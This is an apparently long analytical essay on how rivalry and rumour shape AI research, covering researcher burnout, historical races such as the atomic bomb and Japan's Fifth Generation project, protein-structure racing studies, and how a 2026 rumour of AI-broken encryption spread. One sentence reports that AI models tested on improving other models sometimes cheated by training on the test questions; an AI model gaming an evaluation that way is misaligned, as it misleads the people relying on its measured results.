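The forecaster who tries not to feed cascades disagrees with Ord about priorities. He thinks most people should concentrate on the possibility that AI arrives early, because fewer people will have prepared for it and plans are easier to make when less has changed. He also thinks this work remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at a distant date helps less if AI comes soon. Both men accept a wide range of dates but differ over where an extra hour of work does most good, so neither has to be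 misreading the evidence.

A title that names one year can leave out most of a forecast. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's middle estimate was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. A co-author explained that the team kept 2027 because rewriting a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work and because they still found the year plausible. A reader defended the choice by comparing it with a project that takes four months if each step goes as planned and six once unexpected delays are included. The most likely course of events can be faster than the middle estimate because more things can delay a project than speed it up.

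The choice was reasonable for a story, and the authors were open about their actual forecasts. But anyone who relied on the title would have got a date earlier than either man's middle forecast. People can feel more urgency than the evidence supports in this way, even when nobody exaggerates.

### Pressure at work

Accounts of life inside the industry describe long hours and a fear of falling behind. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the Olmo language models, wrote about both in Interconnects' *Burning out*. People he knows talk about "996", meaning nine to nine, six days a week. He thinks plenty of this is boasting on social media, but says the overwork is also real and has affected him and his friends.

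Lambert compares building models to his time as a competitive rower. Athletes and model builders both train for months without really knowing how well they are doing, and find out only when they meet their best competitors a few times a year. A rival's release therefore gives model builders a rare chance to judge their own work. Between releases, they can easily feel that one more experiment might make the difference.

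Most of the pressure in his account comes from competitors' finished products, which anyone can try, and almost none comes from rumours of secret breakthroughs. He says each new generation of models raises the standard others have to reach, so a half-hearted effort now produces a model nobody will use. Two years earlier, a small team could make a useful contribution by working on one part of the process. If he is right, people who feel they have to move faster are correct.

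Lambert also quotes a Wall Street Journal article about researchers who work up to 100 hours a week. Several compared their circumstances to a war, which he thinks is out of touch. The researchers repeatedly told the newspaper that they chose to work these hours. But people may choose to work late because the research is exciting, because they stand to make a fortune, because a competitor might get there first, or for all of these reasons.

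Long hours can harm judgement whatever causes them. Lambert says he gets worse at spotting technical dead ends as he becomes more exhausted, and that tired people take narrower, less creative approaches. If many teams are this tired, they may be more likely to copy what a rival is known to have done, because copying takes less thought than working out an alternative. Lambert doesn't make that last point, and it would need testing.

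Other researchers are anxious about AI itself. In July 2026 The Information reported that attendees at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul were worried AI would take over their jobs. Ben Rank, who had helped to build a test of how well AI models can improve other models, expected them to match human researchers at this work by December. The models were still worse at it than people, and sometimes cheated by training on the test questions. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told the conference not to worry, because AI lacked the creativity for major breakthroughs and people would spend more time on ideas.

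A researcher could have this worry without knowing anything about rival companies, but it quickly mixes with the pressure of competition. Attendees asked OpenAI staff how close the company was to AI that could develop its own successor. Anyone who thinks the first company to build such AI will keep its lead will also see each step towards automation as affecting who wins. A journalist who sees that attendees are anxious can't tell which part of the news has upset them.

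Researchers also say that excitement about AI affects what they work on. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter of the AAAI's 2025 study, reported that 74 per cent of those who answered a question about hype agreed that it was driving the direction of research. Only 36 per cent of people surveyed chose to answer this set of questions, and they were probably the ones most annoyed by hype. If they were all among the 475 respondents, about 127 people agreed, or 27 per cent of the total. The question was also worded to ask how the mismatch between perception and reality was hindering research, which assumes that it was. And hype includes advertising, news coverage and investors' enthusiasm as well as signals from rival researchers.

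Students also feel pressure to keep up. One doctoral student replied to Lambert on a Saturday night, after spending the day catching up on training techniques for an internship. The student still wanted to read four or five papers to stay relevant in a different area of research. Nobody was forcing the student to do this, but the alternative seemed to be missing out on every interesting project. People in this position are keeping up with a whole field, and they would have a lot to read even if no company ever leaked a rumour.

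These accounts come from people who chose to write or whom a reporter happened to meet, so they can't show how common such pressure is. The interviews with researchers about automating AI research were more systematic and had a stated sample, but they covered what researchers expected to happen, not how they felt at work. A better study could follow the same researchers for a year and record their hours, stress and any projects they dropped. If these changed after a rumour about a rival, and the rumour later proved false, the rumour itself would be the likely cause. If they changed only when a new model came out and proved better, the researchers would be responding to real progress.

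## Earlier races whose records are open

Once a race is over and its records are open, historians can compare what competitors believed about one another with what was true. The race for the atomic bomb is the best-known example. A Japanese computer project, a database of protein structures and the founding of OpenAI allow similar comparisons.

### The missing papers on fission

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium atoms can split, a process called fission. Physicists in several countries soon realised that fission might make a bomb possible. In 1940 American physicists began withholding their papers on fission so that Germany could not use them.

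Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist then stationed near Voronezh as an air force lieutenant, noticed that the leading Western researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He had gone to the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded to his discovery, made with his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium sometimes splits without any outside trigger. An American journal had printed their short report in 1940, but he found no responses. He concluded that the Western researchers were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to argue for a Soviet programme.

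He was right. Britain had begun a secret bomb project in 1941, and the United States was turning its own research into what became the Manhattan Project. The silence was good evidence because few other explanations fitted. Fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics, so it was unlikely that so many people had lost interest at once. Radar work took many physicists away from their laboratories, but that should have reduced the number of papers on every subject instead of removing one. Flerov's main conclusion was also modest. He could infer from the missing papers that a programme existed, but not how close it was to a bomb.

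His letter may have made little difference. Soviet spies had sent home British documents about the bomb the previous autumn, so Stalin's government would probably have learned of the project anyway. It restarted uranium research in September 1942 but kept the work small until the Americans bombed Hiroshima in August 1945.

German physicists could see the same gap in the journals, but they thought they were ahead and felt too little urgency. In 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones. Werner Heisenberg, the most famous of them, at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. We know how surprised the scientists were only because the British were recording them.

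An AI researcher would find Flerov's inference harder to repeat. In Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges*, Lambert says companies normally share less once a technology becomes feasible, so a company that goes quiet may only be protecting something useful. He also points out that nuclear materials give off radiation, while building a powerful AI system looks much like other heavy computer use.

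### The German lead that did not exist

Allied scientists had good reasons to fear a German bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely drafted. It warned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. It also mentioned that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments on uranium. In 1940 Germany captured Belgian uranium and a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material used in some reactors. Many Allied scientists had also studied or worked with the German physicists and knew how good they were.

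They were right that Germany had a programme, which had started in April 1939, months before Einstein's letter, but they overestimated its progress. In early 1942 the German army judged that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. About 70 scientists worked on the programme at its peak, while the Manhattan Project grew to about 130,000 people.

Nearly all the alarming evidence was about Germany's resources rather than its results. Good physicists, uranium and heavy water made a bomb programme possible, but they weren't evidence that anyone was building the factories it would need.

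Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Britain, looked for signs of a German bomb project in the lists of university lectures printed in a German physics journal. He found most physicists teaching their usual subjects in their usual places, whereas a crash programme would have taken many of them away. Hahn's group also kept publishing on the products of fission during the war. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no large bomb project, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted proof.

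In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe, found proof that Germany had neither a bomb nor a working reactor. The mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found it in papers that von Weizsäcker had left behind in Strasbourg. In a cave at Haigerloch the following April, the team found an experimental reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction.

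The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable in 1939, when Germany had a head start and nobody could safely assume it would waste the lead. The fear became less reasonable as evidence against it built up. Allied attacks on the Norwegian heavy-water plant from 1943 held the Germans back, though the German army had already decided against a bomb.

The Manhattan Project continued after news arrived that Germany had given up on building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944 after hearing this, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The United States was still at war with Japan, and the project had gained its own momentum, much as the American missile programme did after 1961.

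### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign experts to a conference in Tokyo and described a new kind of computer that would use many processors at once, work by logical reasoning, and let people talk to it in ordinary language. The ministry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982 with a ten-year schedule.

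Rivals learned of the project from a public plan, but they still had to judge whether it would succeed. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that imitate expert reasoning, thought the threat was serious. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which urged the United States to respond. American researchers were divided, and Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT attacked the book's claims in a long review.

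The responses were large.

| Programme | Country | Years | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing Initiative | United States | 1983–1993 | Military research costing about $1 billion |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation | United States | early 1980s–2000 | Joint research by competing companies |
| Alvey Programme | Britain | 1984–1990 | Research by government and industry, about £350 million |
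| Swedish Institute of Computer Science | Sweden | from 1985 | Research institute |

Britain decided to build its own programme even though Japan had invited it to take part. A British delegation had attended the Tokyo conference and looked into working together. The company ICL, which was negotiating with Fujitsu for its survival, had advised that cooperation would be possible only in very specific areas.

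By 1992 Japan had spent more than $400 million on the project. It had produced five prototype parallel machines, software, and useful research on logic programming. In logic programming, a programmer states facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. The project had not produced a computer that could converse or reason like an expert, and almost nobody bought the technology. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that specialized logic machines were no longer worth the money. The ministry offered to give the software away, including to foreigners.

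The alarm therefore proved wrong, though people had some grounds for it in 1982. Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips, with the ministry's help. But that success was weak evidence that Japan could build a machine that could reason in general. Memory chips were a known product that Japan learned to make better and more cheaply, whereas nobody knew how to build a general reasoning machine.

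Many of those who warned of the threat also had something to gain, though they may all have believed what they said. Feigenbaum had helped found companies that sold expert systems. Officials at DARPA, the American military research agency, already wanted a bigger computing programme, and the Japanese plan helped them argue for one. British AI researchers had lost much of their government funding in the 1970s and welcomed its return.

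The case is also relevant to whether watching rivals distorts a field's direction. The Japanese, British and American programmes all funded systems that reason from stored knowledge, while most of the later progress in AI came from neural networks, which learn from examples. It would be unfair to blame Japan for this, because Western researchers already favoured stored knowledge and the Japanese had taken their ideas about logic programming largely from Europe. Each side could then treat the other's interest as confirmation of its own approach, even though both had started from much the same beliefs. Some of the money was still useful, because it paid for parallel computers and early self-driving vehicles.

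### Protein structures

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied thousands of projects because a few famous stories can't show how competition usually affects research. Their main sample contained 20,434 newly solved structures from the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins and similar molecules.

Structural biology, unlike most sciences, has an agreed way to score a result. The Protein Data Bank records how fine a detail the experiment captured, how well the model fits data held back for checking, and how many parts of the molecule bend at implausible angles. Hill and Stein combined these measures into one index of quality. The database also records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the finished structure, so Hill and Stein could estimate how long the later stages of the work took.

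To estimate which proteins were likely to attract rivals, they then predicted how often other researchers would cite each structure, using facts that scientists could have known beforehand, such as the species the protein came from and how many papers had discussed it. They called this prediction the project's potential, and compared projects at the 90th percentile with those at the 10th.

Among ordinary university and company laboratories, about 6 per cent of low-potential projects ended in a close race, and the share was almost 4 percentage points higher for high-potential projects. The high-potential projects were also completed faster, but their structures were worse. The quality gap of about 0.7 standard deviations would move a typical structure from the middle of the ranking to roughly the bottom quarter.

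Important proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein tested that explanation in several ways. Adjusting for the size of the molecule reduced the gap in quality by only about a tenth. They also compared projects led by the same scientist, in case careless scientists choose fashionable proteins.

Their best comparison used structural genomics consortia, publicly funded groups that solve many different proteins and share the results. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to race to be first. Their work on important proteins suffered less than other researchers' did, and they spent longer on those proteins instead of hurrying. If important proteins were merely difficult, the consortia's work should have suffered just as much. The table shows how high-potential projects differed from low-potential ones, calculated from the paper's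 estimates.

| Comparison | Time saved | Loss of quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laboratories | 2.4 months | 0.67 |
| Projects led by the same scientist | 1.5 months (could be chance) | 0.49 |
| Ordinary laboratories, after subtracting the pattern in the consortia | 4.3 months | 0.39 |

Hill and Stein prefer the last row and think it probably understates the effect on quality, because the consortia may feel some competition too.

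One of Hill and Stein's results fits less well with their finding that competition lowers quality. Teams that had been in an actual race finished about five months faster than teams that hadn't, but their structures were of practically the same quality. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and that the record of races is a poor guide to that fear because it includes only rivals who nearly finished. So they used the fact that human proteins attract more competition than those of other species, and again found that competition lowered quality. But that method assumes that competition is the only reason human proteins differ in quality, which is hard to prove.

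A survey experiment avoids the problem by randomly assigning what each scientist read. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those told that a rival was very probably working on the same thing expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned about 3 per cent fewer checks overall, and 5 to 10 per cent fewer of the most substantial ones, such as repeating the main experiment. More than 8,000 researchers across a range of sciences gave broadly similar answers. However, the project was imaginary, and only about one in ten of the scientists invited replied.

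Other teams later recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. They usually had to start from scratch, at about $120,000 each time, and Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion.

This is the closest thing to a large-sample test of how racing affects research. It covers thousands of projects, remembered or not, measures quality objectively, and includes scientists who had less reason to race. But it doesn't test the effect of watching rivals, because structural biologists are secretive and most teams can't see what their competitors are doing. The results show that people will hurry because of rivals they only suspect, so secrecy alone does not remove the pressure.

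### How likely scientists think they are to lose

Scientists may also hurry more than they need to. In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), the same economists compared the fears of 822 structural biologists with what the database showed. They asked about a paper that the scientist had submitted but not yet published.

| Question | Scientists' average guess | What the records showed |
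|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the first and last rows gives a rough idea of the total error. The scientists' guesses imply an expected loss of about 16 per cent of citations, while the records imply about 0.6 per cent, roughly 25 times less.

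This is the strongest historical evidence that researchers feel more pressure than the facts warrant. The records may miss some defeats, because they cover only rivals working on the same or a nearly identical molecule, and the scientists may have been thinking of looser rivalries. But the pessimism remained when Hill and Stein used the cases closest to the one they asked about. They suggest that better information about how races end might ease scientists' worries.

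Teams that learned of a rival's result after collecting their data, but before depositing a structure, took 1.4 years longer than teams that were beaten after depositing, so the news did not make them rush. They more often added further structures to the paper or studied what the protein does, and some used the winner's structure to help solve their own. The comparison leaves out teams that gave up, so we can't tell from it how everyone reacts.

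In structural biology, the paper that loses a race still gets 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations. An AI company that loses is in a harder position, because its customers can switch to the better product at once. If AI companies expect losing to leave them with a much smaller share, they have better reason to hurry than biologists do.

### How OpenAI's founders saw DeepMind

The lawsuits between Elon Musk and OpenAI have made public many of the emails its founders wrote in 2015 and 2016. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If so, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology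 would belong to the world.

In June he sent Musk a plan for the new laboratory. The plan, which later became an exhibit at trial, called for a small elite team and five people to govern the lab, including the two of them, The Decoder reported. Musk agreed. The founders meant to enter the race and build the first general AI, for everyone's benefit.

They also acted on rumours. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI announced its founding, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone who had joined. He suggested immediately raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The following February, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it was obviously making major progress and feared what would happen if it won.

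Quotations from these emails can be unreliable. Tom's Hardware attributed to Musk the line that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, "could create an AGI dictatorship". Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, wrote it in an email to Musk in September 2017. Sutskever was describing Musk's fear, which he said he and Greg Brockman shared, and went on to warn that Musk himself might gain too much control of OpenAI. The news report left out that warning, even though the original email was available.

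Musk gave a further account at the trial in Oakland in 2026, where he was seeking more than $130 billion, according to *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he traced the whole story of OpenAI to an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours his own species. The argument may well have mattered to him, but he was describing it a decade later in support of his own case, so the emails are better evidence of what the founders thought at the time. The emails are still incomplete, because each side chose which ones to publicise.

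When Altman wrote in May 2015, DeepMind was best known for a program that had learned to play dozens of old Atari video games, many of them as well as a person. This was impressive research but far from general intelligence. In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion at Go, a board game that many experts had expected computers to take another decade to master. DeepMind kept the result secret until late January 2016. OpenAI's founders announced their laboratory before then, and their emails from 2015 don't mention their main rival's major advance.

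Musk was right in February 2016 that DeepMind was making major progress, and a sceptic who relied on published results two months earlier would have underestimated it. But that progress didn't show that DeepMind was about to win. Nobody had general AI in 2016, and success at board games was a poor guide to who would lead in products based on language. In December 2018 Musk told his former colleagues that OpenAI had no chance of mattering beside DeepMind without a dramatic change in execution and resources. OpenAI got a billion dollars from Microsoft the next year and released ChatGPT in 2022. His condition was arguably met, so the forecast wasn't exactly wrong, but the lead he feared was less secure than he thought.

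A more accurate view of DeepMind might not have changed the founders' decision. Altman's argument depended on who would control the technology, and would have applied even if Google had been ten years from success. But their response added another well-funded competitor to the race, which made it harder for any one company to slow down safely.

### What the cases share

Outsiders were much better at detecting a rival's effort than at judging its progress. Flerov was right that the West had a bomb programme, and the Allies were right that Germany had one. Observers were also right that Japan meant to build a reasoning computer and that DeepMind was working towards general AI. People went wrong when they inferred a rival's chances of success from its talent, money or intentions. Researchers who follow AI companies' hiring and spending face the same difficulty.

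The cases also suggest that a rival's progress is rarely the only reason for a response. DARPA wanted a larger budget, Groves had a weapon to finish, and Altman wanted to start a laboratory. These other motives make it hard to tell how much of the urgency came from watching rivals, and they help explain why the effort continued after the threat had shrunk.

But these stories are a poor guide to how often watchers are right, because people choose which ones to retell by how they ended. If the West had had no bomb programme, few people would remember the lieutenant who suspected one after reading some journals. Suppose outsiders raise 100 alarms about rivals, and 10 are correct. If writers retell every correct alarm but only one in ten of the false ones, their readers will hear of 10 successes and 9 failures, and will conclude that alarms are right about half the time. Writers who prefer stories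 of needless panic can make alarms seem less reliable than they are.

Cases where nobody raised an alarm are even easier to miss. Companies that rightly ignored a false rumour leave almost no trace, and those that ignored a true one may never admit it. The protein study largely avoids this problem because it includes every suitable structure in the database, though it too leaves out projects that teams abandoned early.

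## Rumours on social platforms, traced to their sources

Rumours about AI companies leave a better record than most gossip because people spread them in dated public posts. A patient reader can look for the first version, see who passed it on and compare it with what the company later published. Private conversations before the first post are the hardest part to recover.

### How a hint spreads

In August 2026, Axios described how a rumour typically spreads on X. It may begin with "leo", a leaker with more than 34,000 followers and a Discord channel where people discuss the leaks. Kim Isenberg, who posts as "Chubby" to more than 130,000 followers, quickly passes the hint on. A writer, investor or chief executive then adds a guess based on Isenberg's post, and soon hundreds of people are arguing about the guess.

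The audience in this example almost quadruples at the first step, but everyone who joins in is still relying on one post. Axios calls leo reliable but does not report how many of the leaks came true.

A rumour's wording can also change as it spreads. In August 2026 Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggested that Anthropic had already trained a model called Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. Axios wrote that he "theorized" this, while The Innermost Loop's newsletter *welcome to august 19 2026* (2026) wrote that he "reports" it. Without Patel's own post it's hard to say which verb is fairer, but a reader who saw only the newsletter would not have known that the claim might be a guess.

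### When readers ask for evidence

In *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) studied how long it takes before somebody in an online discussion asks for evidence or supplies it. They collected every post made between 1 January and 6 February 2026 on two Reddit forums about AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. This gave them 865 discussions and 1,868 comments. People on r/moltbook mostly speculated about what agents could do, while people on r/openclaw mostly helped one another run them.

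Shi and DiFranzo used a program to search the comments for words such as "source", "proof" and "evidence", phrases such as "I checked", and web links. They recorded when the first match appeared in each discussion, then compared the top quarter of discussions by Reddit score with the rest.

They wrote in their abstract that evidence in popular discussions was "significantly delayed or entirely absent", but their results support only the delay. Popular discussions were more likely than others to contain a match (33 per cent against 16 per cent on r/moltbook, and 54 against 35 on r/openclaw), though the matches came later. When an r/moltbook discussion had a match, it typically took just over four hours to appear if the discussion was popular and about 20 minutes if it was not.

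Those waiting times leave out discussions in which nobody mentioned evidence. Counting every discussion on r/moltbook gives a different result, calculated here from the paper's figures.

| Time since the post | Popular discussions with a match | Other discussions with a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9% | 12% |
| 6 hours | 19% | 14% |
| 24 hours | 27% | 15% |
| End of the study | 33% | 16% |

After an hour, popular discussions were slightly less likely than obscure ones to contain evidence or a request for it, though the difference could easily be chance. By six hours they were more likely to, so a reader who arrived the next day had a better chance of finding either in a popular discussion.

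The longer wait may also just reflect longer conversations. If a post gets two replies in its first half-hour and no more, any match must come early, whereas a post that draws replies for a day can get its first match at any time that day. Shi and DiFranzo didn't compare the timing of these comments with that of comments in general, which would help to show whether people were slow to express scepticism or the conversations were just long.

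Their measure is rough in other ways. The typical wait on r/openclaw was 0.00 hours, or less than about 18 seconds. Few people can read a post, think about it and reply that fast, so many of those matches may be automatic messages that happen to contain a link. The paper describes no step to remove them. A post also needed a score of only 6 to count as popular on r/moltbook, and 3 on r/openclaw, which is tiny compared with the 130,000 followers a rumour can reach. The scores date from the end of the study, so a post may have become popular after someone supplied the evidence.

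Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that they can't say whether popularity causes the delay, and they didn't check whether the claims were true or whether readers believed them. They suggest an experiment showing people the same claim with high or low scores and with early, late or no evidence. Until someone runs it, the study modestly supports the idea that a claim can spread for some hours before anyone questions it, but not the idea that popular claims escape questioning.

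### How some earlier rumours turned out

The best way to judge rumours is to check them against what companies later released. These four all had something definite enough to check.

| Claim | Evidence offered | What emerged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Q* is a major step towards AGI (November 2023) | Unnamed insiders and a staff letter that reporters had not seen | o1, a model much better at step-by-step reasoning | About 10 months |
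| OpenAI's o3 has found a fast way to factor large numbers (around December 2024) | A news article that didn't mention it | No sign of such a method | Nothing after almost two years |
| OpenAI has superintelligence, or nearly has it (January 2025) | Hints from its staff and chief executive, and a planned briefing for US officials | Two AI agents, Operator and deep research | About two weeks |
| Anthropic is testing a successor to Fable 5 (August 2026) | Signs of a new model in some customers' accounts | Fable 5.1 | About two weeks |

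The Q* rumour was the most impressive of these. Reuters reported it in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Its sources said staff had written to the board about a powerful discovery, and that Q* could solve school-level mathematics problems. OpenAI did have an important advance in reasoning, which it released as o1 the following September. But o1 was not AGI, and the suggestion that Q* led to Altman's dismissal has held up less well. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, later said they did so because the board could not trust what he told it.

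Altman helped start the excitement of January 2025 when he wrote early that month that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was turning its attention to superintelligence. Some of his staff posted similar hints. On 20 January he complained that the hype was out of control, said that OpenAI had not built AGI, and told followers to "cut your expectations 100x". That denial deserved more weight than the hints, because a company that wants customers and investors gains little by dampening excitement. OpenAI released Operator three days later and deep research at the start of February, which were useful products but not close to superintelligence.

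The factoring rumour about o3 seems to have begun with a post by George Hotz, a programmer known for unlocking the iPhone. According to MGR Online's *แฮกเกอร์ในตำนาน ออกโรงเตือนความเสี่ยง "ไม่มีสินทรัพย์ดิจิทัลใดปลอดภัยอย่างแท้จริง"*, he warned that no cryptocurrency was safe and attached an article about computer science students who feared for their jobs. Many people took the post as a joke. Adam Back, who runs the Bitcoin company Blockstream, called the claim highly questionable and suggested somebody had misunderstood a joke.

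Another rumour, from September 2026, was that Google had achieved recursive self-improvement. The table omits it because nobody can score it without first deciding what it means, and almost no outcome would clearly disprove a claim this vague. AI companies already used their systems to speed up their own research, so in a loose sense the claim was already true of several of them. In a strict sense, it would mean that a system had designed a better successor with no human help, and that the successor could do the same. Outsiders would struggle for months to tell that from ordinary fast progress.

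Two of the four rumours in the table pointed to something real, but this doesn't tell us how often rumours are right, because remembered rumours are not a random sample. People remember Q* because it came during a boardroom crisis and o1 followed. A fairer test would score everything leo posts in one month and give less credit for easy predictions, such as the one about Fable 5.

### Why people believed the cryptography rumours

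In November 2026 a much bigger rumour spread, that an AI laboratory had broken the encryption protecting the internet. The rumour involved three families of cryptography. RSA, which protects much of online banking and web traffic, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. Bitcoin's digital signatures use elliptic-curve cryptography, which depends on a different mathematical problem. Lattice-based systems are newer, and standards bodies chose them to replace the other two because a future quantum computer should not be able to break them.

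The rumour had some basis. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in a public list of AI incidents, recorded in July that Anthropic's models had found previously unknown weaknesses in some cryptographic algorithms, including candidates for post-quantum use. None of the findings compromised a system in use. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reported that in September an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, used Claude to help break a small RSA key set as a public challenge. That took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. Breaking the 2048-bit keys that protect real traffic would take billions of times more work with published methods.

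Then, on 24 November, both OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of a result that mathematicians regard as a step towards answering whether P equals NP. Google published a new factoring algorithm the next day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, of the University of Texas at Austin, considered it an important theoretical result with no practical use for breaking encryption, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026). Readers who had seen AI systems solve old problems week after week had some reason to think that factoring might be next.

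### From one cryptosystem to another

Alex Thorn, head of research at the cryptocurrency firm Galaxy Digital, searched days of posts to find where the rumour started. COINTURK, a Turkish cryptocurrency site, summarised what he found. The table adds later posts that other outlets reported.

| Date | Who posted | What had supposedly fallen | Basis given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November | An X account called stillibr | Elliptic-curve signatures | Rumours |
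| 20 November | Anthony Leverrier, a quantum researcher | A lattice problem | None; he asked whether it had happened |
| 21 November | An X account called xenoimpulse | Factoring, perhaps soon | A friend who had heard it from inside a laboratory |
| 24 November | Scott Aaronson | Factoring | "Many, many rumors" |
| 24 November | Another X account | P = NP, proved in secret | Something the writer had heard |
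| 28 November | Franz Bruckhoff, an app developer | 2048-bit RSA | Rumours |
| 29 November | Elon Musk | 2048-bit RSA | "A few people" |

None of the people whose posts Thorn traced claimed to have seen the supposed proof, and their posts were about different things. A fast way of factoring would break RSA but would not by itself break elliptic-curve cryptography. A proof that P equals NP would be a much larger discovery, because it would mean that a vast range of problems that look hard have efficient solutions. CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’* reported that Charles Guillemet, the technology chief of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, had heard separate accounts about factoring, elliptic curves and lattices.

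The posters disagreed about which system was affected, which suggested that a rumour was circulating and that few of them knew what it was about. If they had all known about one real result, they should have agreed on at least that detail. An observer could also take the posts as describing three discoveries, or one discovery that people had described badly.

Thorn's date may not be the beginning either. He could find only what people had left in public. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a web page that tracked the claims, traced them back to October speculation about AI and mathematics. Thorn did establish that a specific claim about broken cryptography was circulating on X by 15 November.

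### What Aaronson said, and what people heard

Aaronson had more influence on the story than anyone else in its first ten days. He is an expert on quantum computing and computational complexity, he knows people in the field, and he once worked at OpenAI. He tried harder than most to make clear what he did and didn't know, but much of that was left out as others repeated the story.

On 24 November a reader of his blog asked him about factoring. He replied that he had heard many rumours that one or both laboratories were "sitting on" a fast method, but did not know how much to believe them. The comment soon spread on X. He later crossed it out, wrote that a rumour was a rumour, and asked readers not to present it as evidence that a laboratory had such a method.

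The next day he published a full post about the new mathematics. Near the end he said he was "virtually certain", based on what several reliable sources had told him, that the laboratories had one or more "bombshells" for cryptography. He was much less sure what the discoveries were, and warned that he had seen no details and that the story might have changed as it passed from person to person.

These are two separate claims. Suppose a reader is 95 per cent sure that a laboratory has an important unpublished result in cryptography, and thinks that one such result in 20 would break RSA in practice. The reader should then put the chance that RSA is broken at just under 5 per cent. A reader who applies "virtually certain" to RSA instead would put it at about 95 per cent. Aaronson kept the two claims apart, but someone skimming a headline could easily confuse them. By 26 November, the journal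 Nature had run a headline asking whether AI had "just cracked Internet encryption".

On 27 November he tried again, with a humorous post written as a telephone interview with a financial journalist. He said he now had specific information that a major advance in theoretical cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, was about to appear, but that it would "not lead to imminent danger for any currently deployed cryptosystems". He had also heard more alarming stories about other discoveries, and although he had nothing concrete on those, he felt he had to take them seriously.

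That post was the best public forecast of what Anthropic would publish three days later, but it did little to calm people. He updated it to complain about posts on X that exaggerated his words, and the claim about RSA grew more definite the following day. His corrections to the blog did not change the copies on other sites, and even in December, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) still quoted the comment he had crossed out, though it mentioned that he had done so.

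Aaronson also wondered whether researchers might be moving towards a proof that P does *not* equal NP. Meanwhile, an account on X had claimed that a laboratory had proved that P equals NP. The two may be unrelated, but dropping the word "not" reverses the claim, so third-hand reports of it are unreliable.

### The last weekend of November

On Saturday 28 November Bruckhoff wrote that he had heard rumours that a frontier laboratory had cracked 2048-bit RSA. He named a system and a key size, which made his claim more precise than anything in the earlier posts, though he offered no more evidence than they did. Precision makes a claim sound well informed, but nobody could tell whether Bruckhoff had better sources than the others or had just heard a neater version of the rumour.

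The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said the same day that it saw no AI breakthrough that posed an immediate, practical threat to the cryptography in use. It did not ask customers to move their money. Coinbase holds about 12 per cent of all bitcoin, so it had good reason to look carefully and to avoid a panic.

On Sunday, Weis, the Anthropic engineer, shared the website of a new body called the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Its 21 members included the well-known cryptographers Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins. According to Altcoinlog's *Cryptographers form CIRG as Coinbase plays down AI encryption rumors* (2026), the site offered advice on "how to disclose a break" and listed one statement, marked as forthcoming. Within hours, Weis explained that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he had not been announcing a breakthrough.

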